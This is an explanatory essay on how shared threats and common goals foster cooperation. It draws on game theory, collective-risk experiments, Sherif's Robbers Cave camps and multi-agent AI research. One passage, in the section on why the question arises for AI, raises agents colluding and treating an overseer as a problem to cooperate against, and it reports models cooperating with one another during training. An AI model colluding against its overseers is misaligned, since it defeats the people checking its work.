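# Shared External Challenges as a Route to Cooperation Among AI Agents and Humans

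## What counts as a shared external challenge?

Rivals sometimes cooperate when they face a problem or an opponent that none of them can handle alone. Suppose two companies each run a team of AI agents (programs that act on an owner's behalf), and the teams bid against each other for the same customers. Both teams run on the same rented server, which goes down one night. The first company's agents have the latest backup, the second company's agents have the configuration files, and restoring the server requires both. The teams are still rivals, but neither can bid until the server is running again, so for a few hours they have a strong reason to work together.

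The dead server is a shared external challenge, meaning a problem, threat or opponent outside a group, where the outcome affects every member. Social psychologists have studied such challenges since the late 1940s as a way to reduce hostility between groups of people. Economists model them as games, and AI researchers build them into the simulated worlds where they train agents. The same name now covers quite different things.

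### Circumstance, enemies and rewards

In the simplest version of the case, a disk wore out. This problem, like a drought, arose from circumstances. It may be hard to solve, but no opponent is adjusting its strategy in response to what the teams do.

If an attacker caused the outage, the attacker can watch which team patches slowly and target that team next, or offer to return one team's data if that team leaves the other exposed. This is a common enemy in the strict sense, a shared challenge posed by an opponent that chooses its actions. The economist De Jaegher (2021) uses the term more broadly in *Common-Enemy Effects*, a survey of the research, to cover nature as well as individuals and groups. The narrower sense is useful because an opponent that chooses its actions can try to split the alliance.

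The Society for Personality and Social Psychology recounts that, on a walk during the 1985 Geneva summit, Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether the Soviet Union would help if aliens attacked the United States. Gorbachev, puzzled, agreed that it would. Strictly, aliens who attacked only the United States would be a common enemy only if the Soviet Union expected to suffer too, and sympathy alone would not make them one.

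A shared reward is different from a shared external challenge. Suppose one company buys the other and from then on scores every agent in both teams on the hours the server stays up. The server is the same, but the owner has changed what counts as success, and every agent's payoff now depends on the joint result. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between symmetric and identical goals. Two agents that each want a prize only one can win have symmetric goals, and they are rivals. Agents have identical goals only if they win the prize as a team or not at all. People rarely have identical goals in this sense, since even teammates who both want to win a match may each want to score the winning point. A designer can bring AI agents much closer to having identical goals.

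A designer can also leave the rewards separate and build the common interest into the situation. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test scenarios for learning agents, includes one in which two agents share a room of apples that takes both of them to defend against outsiders. Each must trust the other to guard the territory and not to over-harvest the patch, which the document describes as trust "born of mutual self interest". The outsiders are a common enemy, so the partners have good reason to cooperate even though their rewards are separate. If they do cooperate, that is evidence about how agents respond to a common enemy, and it is much more surprising than cooperation among agents with a single team score.

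### What everyone wants and nobody can do alone

A challenge can affect everyone and still produce no joint effort. In *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* (1958), the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif set out two further conditions. Drawing on his summer-camp studies of rival groups of boys, he defined superordinate goals as goals that members of two or more groups in conflict find compelling and highly appealing, and that the groups can't attain with their separate resources and energies.

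Either condition can fail. If the second company has a spare server, its agents have no urgent wish to repair the old one. If the first company's agents can do the whole repair themselves, the others may wait for them to finish. Sharing a machine doesn't meet the conditions by itself. Two teams that run their own jobs side by side are in contact, but neither needs anything from the other, and Sherif distinguished contact from interdependence.

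A real danger can affect all the parties without all of them wanting to do something about it, because what they want depends on what they notice and believe. In *Creative Alternatives To A Deadly Showdown*, written in 1964 with nuclear war in mind, Sherif called human survival the most inclusive superordinate goal there is, but complained that it wasn't working as one. Experts were arguing over whether 100 million or 500 million people would die, which made the need to act seem less urgent. In his camps, everybody had been able to see the need.

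Sherif's definition concerns groups. A person's ingroup is the group they belong to, and an outgroup is one they don't belong to. Sherif counted a collection of individuals as a group only if its members had fairly settled roles toward one another and shared norms. It isn't obvious that a team of software agents qualifies. Writers on AI usually apply these terms more loosely, to agents that have the same owner, the same training or just the same team label.

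### Common interest, conflict and the games between

Game theory can describe more exactly how far interests agree. A game is any situation in which each player's result depends on the other players' choices as well as their own, and a payoff is a number for how good a result is for a player. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) place games on a range from pure common interest, where whatever raises one player's payoff raises everyone's, to pure conflict, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. All games in between are mixed-motive, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly clash.

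Pure conflict is rare. If two players have two moves each and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the great majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player makes pure conflict rarer still, because it usually gives some pair an opportunity to cooperate, even if the only interest they share is a common enemy ("if only against the third player", as Dafoe and colleagues put it).

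The server case is mixed-motive because the teams agree about the server but disagree about the customers, and they may also disagree about who should do the work. A public good is a benefit that everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped provide it. Street lighting and national defence are the usual examples, and a restored server comes close, since it runs for both teams. Free-riding means taking the benefit of a joint effort while contributing less than one's share.

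According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, free riding is tempting when each member's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, a member would probably lose more by contributing than their contribution would bring them, and one member's choice has little effect on what the rest do. A member can then reason that the benefit will come anyway if the others contribute, and that one more contribution won't produce it if they don't. If everyone reasons this way, the benefit is never produced, so the group has a free-rider problem even though no one is free riding.

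The number of participants matters a great deal. David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own together, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but that a thousand neighbours will never manage it. Two server teams that each hold an indispensable file are like Hume's two neighbours. But within a team of fifty agents, any one agent may be able to idle unnoticed, so Sherif's second condition can hold between the teams without preventing free-riding within them.

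Two games recur throughout the research on this subject, and they differ in whether temptation or doubt stands in the way of cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate. The name comes from a story in which a prosecutor separately tempts two accomplices to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a gentler version. Bill and Rose each own a cap, his blue and hers red, and each likes the other's colour better. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hand over their cap or keep it. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2.

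In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can hunt hare alone. The table gives one player's payoff in each game. "Cooperate" means handing over the cap or hunting the stag.

| | Both cooperate | Only this player cooperates | Only the other cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (caps) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

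With the caps, if Rose hands hers over, Bill gets 3 by keeping his and 2 by giving it up. If she keeps hers, he gets 1 by keeping his and 0 by giving it up. Keeping is better for him either way, and Rose is in the same position, so they end with 1 each when they could have had 2. The hunters face no such temptation, but they lack assurance about each other. A hunter whose partner goes for the stag does best by going too, getting 4 instead of 3. But a hunter whose partner goes for hare gets nothing by waiting for the stag. Someone who thinks the partner equally likely to do either expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and will sensibly take the hare.

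Which of the two games a challenge creates may depend on its source. In *Cooperation and the common enemy effect*, De Jaegher and Hoyer (2012) derive a prisoner's dilemma from a natural threat and a stag hunt from a common enemy.

### Agents that learn and agents that read

Much of the evidence about artificial agents comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings and takes an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to favor actions that lead to more reward over time. Saying that such an agent "wants" something is shorthand for saying that training produced a policy that tends to collect the reward a designer chose.

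When several agents learn at once, their training partners matter. In self-play, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself or with its regular training partners. In cross-play, researchers put together agents from separate training runs. An agent can do very well in self-play and badly in cross-play, even when all the agents have identical goals, because conventions that each work well can be incompatible. As Hammond and colleagues point out, driving on either the left or the right is safe, as long as everyone on the road does the same. Philosophers call this a coordination problem, where the obstacle is missing information rather than a conflict of interest. Free-riding is a different failure, though the two can produce the same scores.

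Language-model agents are a newer kind of agent. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce more text, and it acts as an agent when it takes actions over several steps, often with tools or other agents. A designer can give these agents a common goal through the reward during training, as before, or through instructions at the time of use, for example by telling a group of agents that they are all on one side and must save the server. Such an instruction doesn't change the model itself, and the next user can replace it.

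### Joint action, attitudes and what lasts

Suppose the two teams restore the server. Someone who reports that the crisis "produced cooperation" may mean that the teams acted together while the challenge lasted, that they came to regard each other differently, or that they went on cooperating after the server was back. Each of these can happen without the others, so they aren't stages of one process.

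A change in incentives is enough for joint action. The encyclopedia's article on free riders separates solutions that change the outcomes of people's actions, such as a penalty for shirking, from solutions that change their preferences. A shared challenge changes outcomes first. When the server is down, the parties gain nothing from hostility and a lot from repair. When the challenge ends, the old outcomes return, and perhaps the old behaviour too. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961), a book on one of the camps, mentions that friction between the groups at first came back "after the challenge had been met".

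Attitudes are harder to measure. Researchers can ask people whom they like, but it isn't clear what would count as an attitude in an AI agent. The best available substitute is probably whether the agent values another's success for its own sake. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) shows how little behaviour alone reveals about this. An agent that gives up some of its own credits to help another may value the other's welfare. It may equally expect a favour in return, or have similar goals and expect the other to spend the credits on them. Researchers can tell these explanations apart when the agents' interests conflict. If a copy's reward is opposed to its own, an agent that has been helping the copy out of concern for the group should continue, while one that has been helping because they shared goals should stop.

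Lasting cooperation doesn't prove goodwill either. The companies might set up a permanent exchange of backups only because it saves both of them money. A learning agent might go on cooperating because its training has ended and its policy is fixed, even if another policy would now serve it better. And two teams that did come to think well of each other could soon be in conflict again if their owners send them after the same customer. Evidence for one of the three results is therefore not evidence for the other two. An experiment that stops when the challenge stops can't show what happens afterward, and friendlier ratings don't show that anyone did the work.

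### Why the question arises for AI

In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues noted that groups of AI agents were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to commanders in battle. They expected many more, because agents that act on their own have an advantage over systems that wait for a human, and because software is easy to copy. Each agent works for a person or organisation, called its principal. When principals' interests diverge, agents that serve them faithfully pursue diverging goals, so making every agent loyal to its principal doesn't prevent conflict between agents.

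Unlike a camp counsellor or head of state dealing with people, a designer can choose what the agents get rewarded for. Within one company, this may remove the rivalry entirely, though *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes such fully cooperative settings as a particularly easy case that sidesteps the harder problems. Neither owner in the server case, however, can change the rewards of the other's agents. Cooperation between owners has to come from an agreement or from the situation itself, which is why shared challenges look attractive there.

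Some cooperation is unwelcome, such as collusion, in which some parties coordinate to benefit themselves at the expense of others or of those who check them. Agents that readily cooperate against an outside problem might also treat an overseer, a person or system whose job is to check their work and report faults, as a problem to cooperate against. Perrault and Wilder discuss recent incidents in which OpenAI models cooperated with one another during training runs, often in ways that lowered an individual instance's chance of success. The models may have valued the group's success, or near-copies may just find it easy to coordinate. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

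## When does a shared challenge make cooperation pay?

Two rival teams may both want a failed server restored and still do nothing about it. An agent benefits from helping only if it gains more than it gives up, given what the others do. A shared challenge encourages cooperation if it shifts that balance toward helping, and whether it does depends largely on how the agents' separate efforts combine.

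### Efforts that add up and efforts that need each other

Suppose each of two players can make an effort that reduces their own payoff by 3. In one version of the challenge, each effort adds 2 to both players' payoffs. Pumping out a shared cellar is roughly like this, since each hour at the pump lowers the water for both households. In another version, both players gain 4 if both make the effort and nothing otherwise, like two guards who must each hold one of a town's two gates to keep it safe. The table gives one player's payoff after subtracting 3 for any effort that player makes.

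| | Both make the effort | Only this player does | Only the other does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efforts add up | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Both efforts needed | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

If both players make the effort, each ends up with 1 in either version. But when efforts add up, a player gives up 3 to make the effort and gets 2 back from it, so making the effort leaves that player 1 worse off whatever the partner does. Neither player makes the effort, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

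When both efforts are needed, a player whose partner is working gets 1 by working too and 0 by idling. Neither player then gains by changing course alone, so mutual effort is an equilibrium. Mutual idleness is also an equilibrium, because a player who works alone achieves nothing and loses 3, compared with a loss of 1 when efforts add up. This game is a stag hunt, and it demands a lot of trust. A player who thinks the partner will work with probability *q* expects 4*q* − 3 from working, which is positive only if *q* is above 3/4.

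This contrast is central to De Jaegher and Hoyer's 2012 argument about common enemies. They assume that the value of defence against a natural threat depends on the players' total effort, while the value of defence against an enemy depends only on the smallest effort, because an enemy can target the weakest point. Under these assumptions, a well-meaning government that knows a threat is natural may prefer not to tell the public, because people who believe they face an enemy have more reason to do their part. An enemy, in turn, has reason to attack at random, as nature would, so that the defenders go back to free-riding.

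The source of a threat is only a rough guide to the game, though. An enemy can make every contribution necessary, but so can other things. Floods are natural, and because the water comes over the lowest stretch of the dyke, every stretch has to be high enough. The server's disk failed from wear, and the repair still needed both teams.

A common enemy doesn't always make cooperation worthwhile. *Collective action and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2016) found that an intelligent attacker makes a difference only if the defenders set their defences first and visibly, which exposes anyone who hasn't defended, and the attacker can't commit to attacking at random. Even then, the attacker's presence can make joint defence more or less likely, depending on the costs and benefits. It can make joint defence less likely even where joint defence would give the defenders the largest total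 payoff.

In a model by Hugh-Jones (2011), attackers judge how cooperative a group is by how its members respond when one of them is attacked. Banding together the first time may deter later attacks, so purely selfish members can have a reason to defend each other. The group's reputation is itself a good that depends on the weakest link, presumably because abandoning one member is enough to show attackers that the group is uncooperative.

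### A target and a risk

Often a group only has to raise enough in total, no matter who gives what. The standard game for such cases is the collective-risk dilemma, in which players must jointly reach a contribution target or risk losing what they kept. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, half of what the group started with, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability *p*.

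Suppose the players care only about their own average payoff. If the pool falls short of 120, everyone who contributed would have done better to keep the money, so the only equilibrium in which the group fails is the one where nobody gives anything. That equilibrium is hard to escape because no single player has 120 to give. If the pool exceeds 120, someone could have given 2 less and the group would still have reached the target. A successful equilibrium must therefore total exactly 120, so that every contribution is needed.

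A player who gives *x* in such an equilibrium keeps 40 − *x*. The best alternative is to give nothing and let the target fail, which leaves the player with 40 × (1 − *p*) on average. Contributing *x* is at least as good only if *x* is no more than 40 × *p*. Six players will therefore give at most 240 × *p* in total, which reaches 120 only if *p* is at least 1/2.

When *p* is 0.3, no player will give more than 12, so the pool can't exceed 72. The group is also better off not aiming for the target, since each player expects to end with 28 if everyone keeps everything, compared with 20 if they split the target equally. Missing the target at this risk level is a sensible gamble, and it would be a mistake to count it as a failure to cooperate.

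With *p* at 0.9, each player is willing to give up to 36. An equal split leaves everyone with 20, while giving nothing and missing the target leaves them with 4 on average. The challenge now makes cooperation worthwhile, but it doesn't determine who contributes. It would also be an equilibrium for three players to give 36 each, a fourth to give 12 and the last two to give nothing. The two free-riders would then finish with 40 and the three largest contributors with 4, which is no better than they could expect if everyone gave nothing. Whatever the group achieves, members who give less finish ahead of those who give more. Everyone giving nothing is still an equilibrium at this risk.

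When Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in 2008, they had ten groups of six students play it at each of three risk levels. At a risk of 90 percent, five of the ten groups reached the target, and the others missed it narrowly. At 50 percent one group succeeded, and at 10 percent none did. The result at 50 percent is less surprising than it looks, because that is exactly where an equal split and a gamble are worth the same, and where the target is an equilibrium only if all six players give precisely 20. The failures at 90 percent are more troubling. Those players had a great deal to gain from success and ten rounds in which to watch each other's contributions, and half the groups still fell short. (Language models respond to the risk much less than people do, as four of the five that Huynh and colleagues tested gave roughly an equal share at every risk level above zero.)

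### When nobody knows how much is enough

Everyone in that game knows the target, but a group trying to stop a fishery from collapsing or keep the climate from tipping into a new state usually doesn't. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the effect of not knowing the target with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

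When the threshold was fixed at 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the other two, one member fell far short of a pledge. All ten groups avoided the loss in another condition, where the students knew the threshold but knew only that the damage would be between €10 and €20. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, groups bought about 77 on average, well below the lowest possible threshold. Across this condition and another in which the damage was also uncertain, the loss was inevitable in 16 of 20 groups and at least 80 percent likely in the other four.

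The two kinds of uncertainty have such different effects because they differ in how much they change a player's incentive to hold back one chip. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 chips and a group is about to buy exactly that many. A member who skips one expensive chip saves €1 but forgoes its €0.05 return and causes a certain loss of €15. Uncertainty about the damage hardly changes this incentive, because the average loss is still €15.

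Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere in a range, and the group has bought enough chips to be safe even if it is at the top. Skipping one chip still saves a player €0.95. If the range is 10 chips wide, skipping raises the chance of disaster by a tenth, which costs the player €1.50 on average, so the chip is worth buying. If the range is 20 wide, the expected cost is only €0.75, and the player does better to hold back. The switch comes at a width of about 15.8 chips. Uncertainty about the threshold has then turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, because the group would still gain from the chip. Even when the range is 100 wide, a €1 chip saves the ten members €1.50 between them on average and pays them another €0.50.

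Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested ranges on both sides of that line, with ten groups for each.

| Where the threshold could lie (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
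| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapses about where the theory predicts. The match isn't exact, because the theory also predicts full success for the range from 145 to 155, but with ten groups in each condition the drop from eight successful groups to four could be chance. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results so closely that they are probably the same groups, in which case only the three middle rows are new evidence. Students who knew the threshold used pledges to coordinate, while those who faced a wide range used them mainly to get others to contribute.

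Better information about the threshold can help groups cooperate if it is precise enough and comes in time. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play the ten-round game in groups of six. In three of the four conditions, players knew at the start only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. In the sixth round, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that it lay between $108 and $132, and others that it lay between $84 and $156. The narrow warning raised cooperation, though not reliably enough to prevent disaster, and the wide one didn't help. They also cite earlier experiments in which people cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold at all. So even a vague danger seems to increase cooperation, though a group may still fall well short of the threshold.

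### Competition between groups, or just a target?

Many experiments have found that people contribute more to their own group when it competes with another. Rivalry with outsiders might explain this, but Jordan, Jordan and Rand (2017), in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, noted that a competition for a prize also creates a threshold, because the group has to contribute more than its rival to win. They tried to separate the effects of rivalry and the threshold in four studies with 2,828 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

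Each participant belonged to a group of ten and started with 30 units, worth a cent each. The experimenters doubled whatever the members contributed and divided it equally among the ten. Some groups played only this game. Others could also win a prize of 10 units per member by contributing more than a rival group, which then got no prize. A third set could win the prize by beating what another group had contributed earlier, so their winning took nothing from any other group. From the second study on, a fourth set had to beat a randomly chosen number instead of another group's contribution.

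Without a prize, people contributed an average of 52 to 59 percent of their units, depending on the study. With any of the three thresholds, they contributed 65 to 75 percent, and competition did no better than the other two. The studies could have missed a small extra effect of competition, but they were large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of about five percentage points. Telling the groups without a prize that groups typically contribute 200 units didn't close the gap, so the thresholds didn't work only by suggesting a number.

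Competition produced no extra cooperation, and it made people less friendly to outsiders. Jordan and colleagues asked participants how happy they would be if a member of their own group, or of another group, won or lost money in a later study. Regard for outsiders, measured as the difference between their answers for winning and losing, was 0.07 after a competition and between 0.12 and 0.17 in the other conditions. Regard for the participant's own group was slightly higher with any threshold than without one.

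These results are good evidence that a target raises contributions, but weaker evidence that it does so by making them profitable. A participant who contributed all 30 units got 6 back, a net loss of 24, and the prize was worth only 10, so even someone certain that their contribution would decide the outcome would have lost money. In the fourth study, the prize was only the label "gold-star contributor", and the pattern was the same. Jordan and colleagues suggest that people value winning for the status it usually brings, or carry over habits from settings where reaching a target does benefit them. If either is right, a challenge can change people's behaviour by more than its effect on their earnings would explain.

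Majolo and Romero (2018), in *Commentary: No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, object that the experiment separates competition from thresholds, when every contest in nature has a threshold because an animal has to outdo its opponent to win. A red deer stag's chances of mating, for example, depend on how its antlers compare with its rivals', not their absolute size. They argue that evolution therefore can't have shaped a response to competition apart from a response to thresholds, so comparing the two in a laboratory reveals little about how cooperation evolved. They accept that thresholds can exist without competition, such as the height at which an animal sleeping in a tree is safe from ground predators.

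The objection has some force against conclusions about human evolution, the subject Jordan and colleagues were debating. It matters much less to someone designing a task, who can choose between a rival and a plain target. The experiment compares those two options about as directly as one could ask, at least for strangers making a single decision over 30 cents.

### When a harsher challenge lowers cooperation

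The payoff argument is only one of several explanations of why a common enemy might bring people together. De Jaegher distinguishes four strands of research in his 2021 survey. The first is the argument that a threat makes each player's effort more critical, as in the games above. The second consists of experiments on how people's behaviour changes when groups interact. Researchers in the third strand treat the alliance as a coalition in a contest, where some players join forces against another. Those in the fourth try to formalise the saying that the enemy of my enemy is my friend, for example by letting players care about each other's payoffs or reward those who have helped others.

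*By-product mutualism and the ambiguous effects of harsher environments* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2016) shows that a worse threat can reduce cooperation as well as increase it, even when the threat works by making each effort more critical. In a harsher environment, a player who abandons a joint effort suffers more from the resulting damage, which keeps existing cooperation going. The paper calls this the boomerang effect. But a player who starts working alone also achieves less, which makes cooperation harder to start. The paper calls this the sucker effect.

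The two-player example at the start of this section shows both. Joint effort is again worth 4 to each player. Under a mild challenge, a lone effort is worth 2 to each, and the second effort adds the other 2. Under a harsh challenge, a lone effort is worth 0.5 to each, and the second adds 3.5. Larger prey could have this effect on a pair of hunters, since one hunter can do little alone.

If effort takes 3 off a player's payoff, neither player works under the mild challenge. Under the harsh one, a player whose partner is working gains 3.5 by joining in, so both can end up working. If effort takes off only 1, both players work under the mild challenge whatever they expect of each other, because each player's own effort always brings them 2. Under the harsh challenge, working alone brings a player less than 1, so two players who distrust each other may both stay idle.

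De Jaegher (2019) found in *Adversity and cooperation in heterogeneous pairs* that this pattern can reverse when one player benefits much more than the other. Suppose the stronger player gets 90 percent of the total benefit and everything else stays the same. If effort reduces a player's payoff by 3, the stronger player defends alone under the mild challenge, because a lone effort produces 4 and 90 percent of that is 3.6. The weaker player free-rides. Under the harsh challenge, a lone effort produces only 1, so the stronger player gives up, and the weaker player's share is far too small to make joining worthwhile. If effort reduces payoff only slightly, the harsh challenge instead leads the weaker player to join in.

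| Players | Cost of effort | Who works under the mild challenge | Who works under the harsh challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3 | Neither | Both or neither |
| Equal | 1 | Both | Both or neither |
| Very unequal | 3 | Only the stronger | Neither |
| Very unequal | 0.5 | Only the stronger | Both |

A real case would be hard to assign to a row in advance. The model holds the cost of effort fixed while the challenge gets harsher, but De Jaegher points out that larger prey may also be more costly to hunt. He adds that costs matter only relative to benefits, and that neither is easy to measure in animals.

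A similar problem arises when the players have to build the alliance itself. Hoyer and De Jaegher (2023), in *Network disruption and the common-enemy effect*, model players who form links while an adversary tries to break up the network. If only one link exists, the adversary will strike it or one of the players it connects, so nobody wants to form the first link. The threat may push the players towards an efficient network, but it can also make the network collapse.

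In larger groups, a harsher challenge may require more members to take part. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* (De Jaegher, 2020) shows that cooperation can be hardest to sustain when about half the group has to help, rather than all of it. A member's effort changes the outcome only if the number of others helping is exactly one short of the number required. In groups of seven drawn at random from a large population, if four members must help, the chance that exactly three of the other six do so is at most about 31 percent, whatever share of the population cooperates. The chance of being the deciding member can reach 40 percent if six must help, and can approach certainty if all seven must.

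Suppose each member of a group of seven gains 1 if the group succeeds and loses 0.35 by helping. Cooperation can then survive if success requires one, two, six or all seven members to help, but not if it requires three, four or five. When all seven must help, the cooperation that survives includes everyone, but it is hard to reach because helping is worthwhile only once about 84 percent of the population already helps.

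## Do common goals end hostility between groups of people?

Two hostile groups may find it worthwhile to work together on a shared challenge and still dislike each other as much as before. Muzafer Sherif suspected that repeated joint work would also reduce the dislike, and he and his colleagues ran three summer camps for boys between 1949 and 1954 to test this. The boys were mostly 11 or 12 years old and came from white, Protestant, middle-class homes with two parents. Their parents knew the camps were part of a research project, but not that the staff intended to set the boys against each other. The boys knew nothing about the research.

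The staff had much the same plan for each camp, which was to form two groups, make them compete for prizes, and then try to reconcile them. Only the third camp ended in reconciliation.

### The camps of 1949 and 1953

At the first camp, in Connecticut, the staff waited until the boys had made friends and then split the friends between two groups, the Red Devils and the Bulldogs. The groups competed and came to dislike each other. The staff then united them against a common enemy, a softball team from outside the camp. Sherif later wrote that this worked, but that he didn't use it again because uniting some groups against others leads to larger conflicts in the long run. But Bazar writes in *Journey to Robbers Cave*, a history of the camps based on their archive, that the peace was temporary, the boys gained a third group to be hostile to, and the Red Devils and the Bulldogs never resolved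 their conflict.

The second camp, in New York State, ended early. While the staff were still trying to turn the Panthers and the Pythons against each other, the boys discovered that the camp was an experiment. Gina Perry, who traced former campers for her book *The Lost Boys* (2018), writes that the staff had secretly interfered with the boys' belongings so that each group would blame the other, and that the boys came to suspect the staff. Sherif at first acknowledged in print that the discovery had ended the study. Bazar notes that in later accounts he blamed "unfavorable conditions" and "errors in judgment".

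### Robbers Cave, 1954

For the third camp, in Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma, Sherif chose boys who had never met. He split them into two groups and kept the groups apart at first. The groups called themselves the Eagles and the Rattlers. A tournament with pocket knives as prizes then brought them into conflict. The Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag, and the groups raided each other's cabins. At the end of this stage, Sherif and colleagues asked the boys to name their friends in the camp, and about 93 percent of the choices were members of the boy's own group.

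The staff first tried contact without a common goal. Over roughly two days, they brought the groups together seven times, for meals, films, firecrackers and two short research tasks, and each time they withdrew and let the boys do as they liked. The boys sat with their own group and traded insults. During one of the tasks, a Rattler noticed that his pencil's brand was "Eagle" and dropped it in disgust, and most of the other Rattlers did the same. The last meeting, a lunch, ended in a fight with bread rolls and mashed potatoes, which the two groups promised to resume at supper.

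That afternoon the camp ran out of drinking water. The staff had closed a valve at the tank, more than a mile away up the mountain, and rolled two boulders over it. They had also stuffed sacking into the tank's tap. They told the boys that they couldn't find the fault and needed about 25 people to search the line. Boys from both groups volunteered, but each search party was made up of only Eagles or only Rattlers. The groups met at the tank, thirsty, and spent most of an hour trying to clear the tap, taking turns with one another's knives and offering many suggestions. When a staff member cleared it with a wrench, the Rattlers let the Eagles drink first because the Eagles had come without canteens.

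At supper the same evening, they threw food at each other again. It began good-naturedly but became serious enough to need stopping. This relapse is the best-known detail of the episode, but it is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, since the boys were keeping a promise they had made at lunch. Still, the friendliness at the tank clearly hadn't led them to drop the promise. The food fights ended at breakfast, for a reason that had little to do with the water. The cook told the boys that cleaning up took so much time that she wouldn't be able to keep making such good meals. Later that day, on hearing of a possible camping trip, the leader of the Rattlers asked whether "those damn Eagles" were going too.

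The next common goal was paying for a film. The boys wanted to see *Treasure Island*, but the staff said it would cost $15 and the camp couldn't pay all of it. One Eagle proposed that the Rattlers pay $10 and the Eagles nothing. A Rattler proposed that the Eagles pay the whole sum. They settled on $3.50 from each group, with the camp paying the rest. With 11 Rattlers and 9 Eagles, that came to 31 cents for each Rattler and 39 for each Eagle, but the boys thought it fair because the groups paid the same. They still mostly sat with their own group at the film. By the next morning, they had agreed to take turns going into meals first.

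The greatest change came on an overnight trip to a lake 60 miles away. The driver of the truck that was supposed to fetch lunch pretended that it would not start. The boys tied the rope from their tug-of-war contests to the bumper and pulled together until the engine started. The higher-ranking Eagles had just decided to cook separately, but the food arrived in bulk, with the meat in a single 8-pound can. While the boys were still arguing about it, some of them began to make lunch together. To put up their tents, the groups had to exchange poles and stakes, which the staff had mixed up on purpose. Before supper, the driver again pretended that the truck would not start, and Eagles and Rattlers pulled side by side on the same ropes.

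On the last day the boys asked to go home on one bus. The Rattlers still had $5 they had won in a contest against the Eagles, and at a stop on the way they spent it on malted milks for everyone. Several boys told the observers they knew the money would have bought everything the Rattlers wanted for themselves.

Sherif and colleagues measured the boys' attitudes after the tournament and again at the end of the camp. They asked each boy to name his friends and the boys he most disliked, and to rate the other group on six traits. The harshest rating applied to the whole group, for instance that all of them were stinkers.

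| | After the tournament | End of the camp |
|---|---|---|
| Rattlers' friendship choices that went to Eagles | 6.4% | 36.4% |
| Eagles' friendship choices that went to Rattlers | 7.5% | 23.2% |
| Rattlers' dislikes that went to Eagles | 75% | 15% |
| Eagles' dislikes that went to Rattlers | 95% | 47.1% |
| Harshest ratings in the Rattlers' view of the Eagles | 21.2% | 1.5% |
| Harshest ratings in the Eagles' view of the Rattlers | 36.5% | 5.6% |

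If the boys had chosen friends without regard to group, about 47 percent of the Rattlers' choices would have gone to Eagles and 58 percent of the Eagles' choices to Rattlers, because those were the other group's shares of the boys each could choose from. The Rattlers' choices moved nearly three quarters of the way to these levels, and the Eagles' less than a third. The leader of the Eagles, who had gained his standing in the tournament, made friends with individual Rattlers but kept saying that the Eagles should do things by themselves, and his group followed him less and less.

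### How much was due to the common goals?

Twenty boys in one camp are a small basis for a conclusion about conflict between groups. The boys also watched and copied each other, so their answers weren't independent, and the experiment in effect had a sample of one pair of groups.

The experiment also had no comparison group of similarly hostile boys who spent the same days without common goals. The tournament had ended several days before the trip to the lake, so some of the hostility might have faded anyway. The attitude measures can't show whether it did, because the staff took them only twice, before the contact stage and after the joint tasks. The case for the common goals therefore depends on the daily observations, in which the insults continued throughout the contact stage and became rarer as the joint tasks went on. Most of these observations came from the boys' own counsellors, who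 knew what the experiment was meant to show, as did the other staff who made independent checks.

The two stages also differed in more than the common goal. During the contact stage, the adults walked away and left hungry boys waiting in a crowd outside the dining hall. During the joint tasks, they made announcements, joined the search parties, unblocked the tap and helped cook the steaks. The later stage also included treats such as the film, the lake and a drive to Arkansas. The water failure also involved a possible common opponent. To keep the boys from blaming the staff, the counsellors had told them that vandals had tampered with the water system in the past, so some of the boys may have thought they were repairing an enemy's damage.

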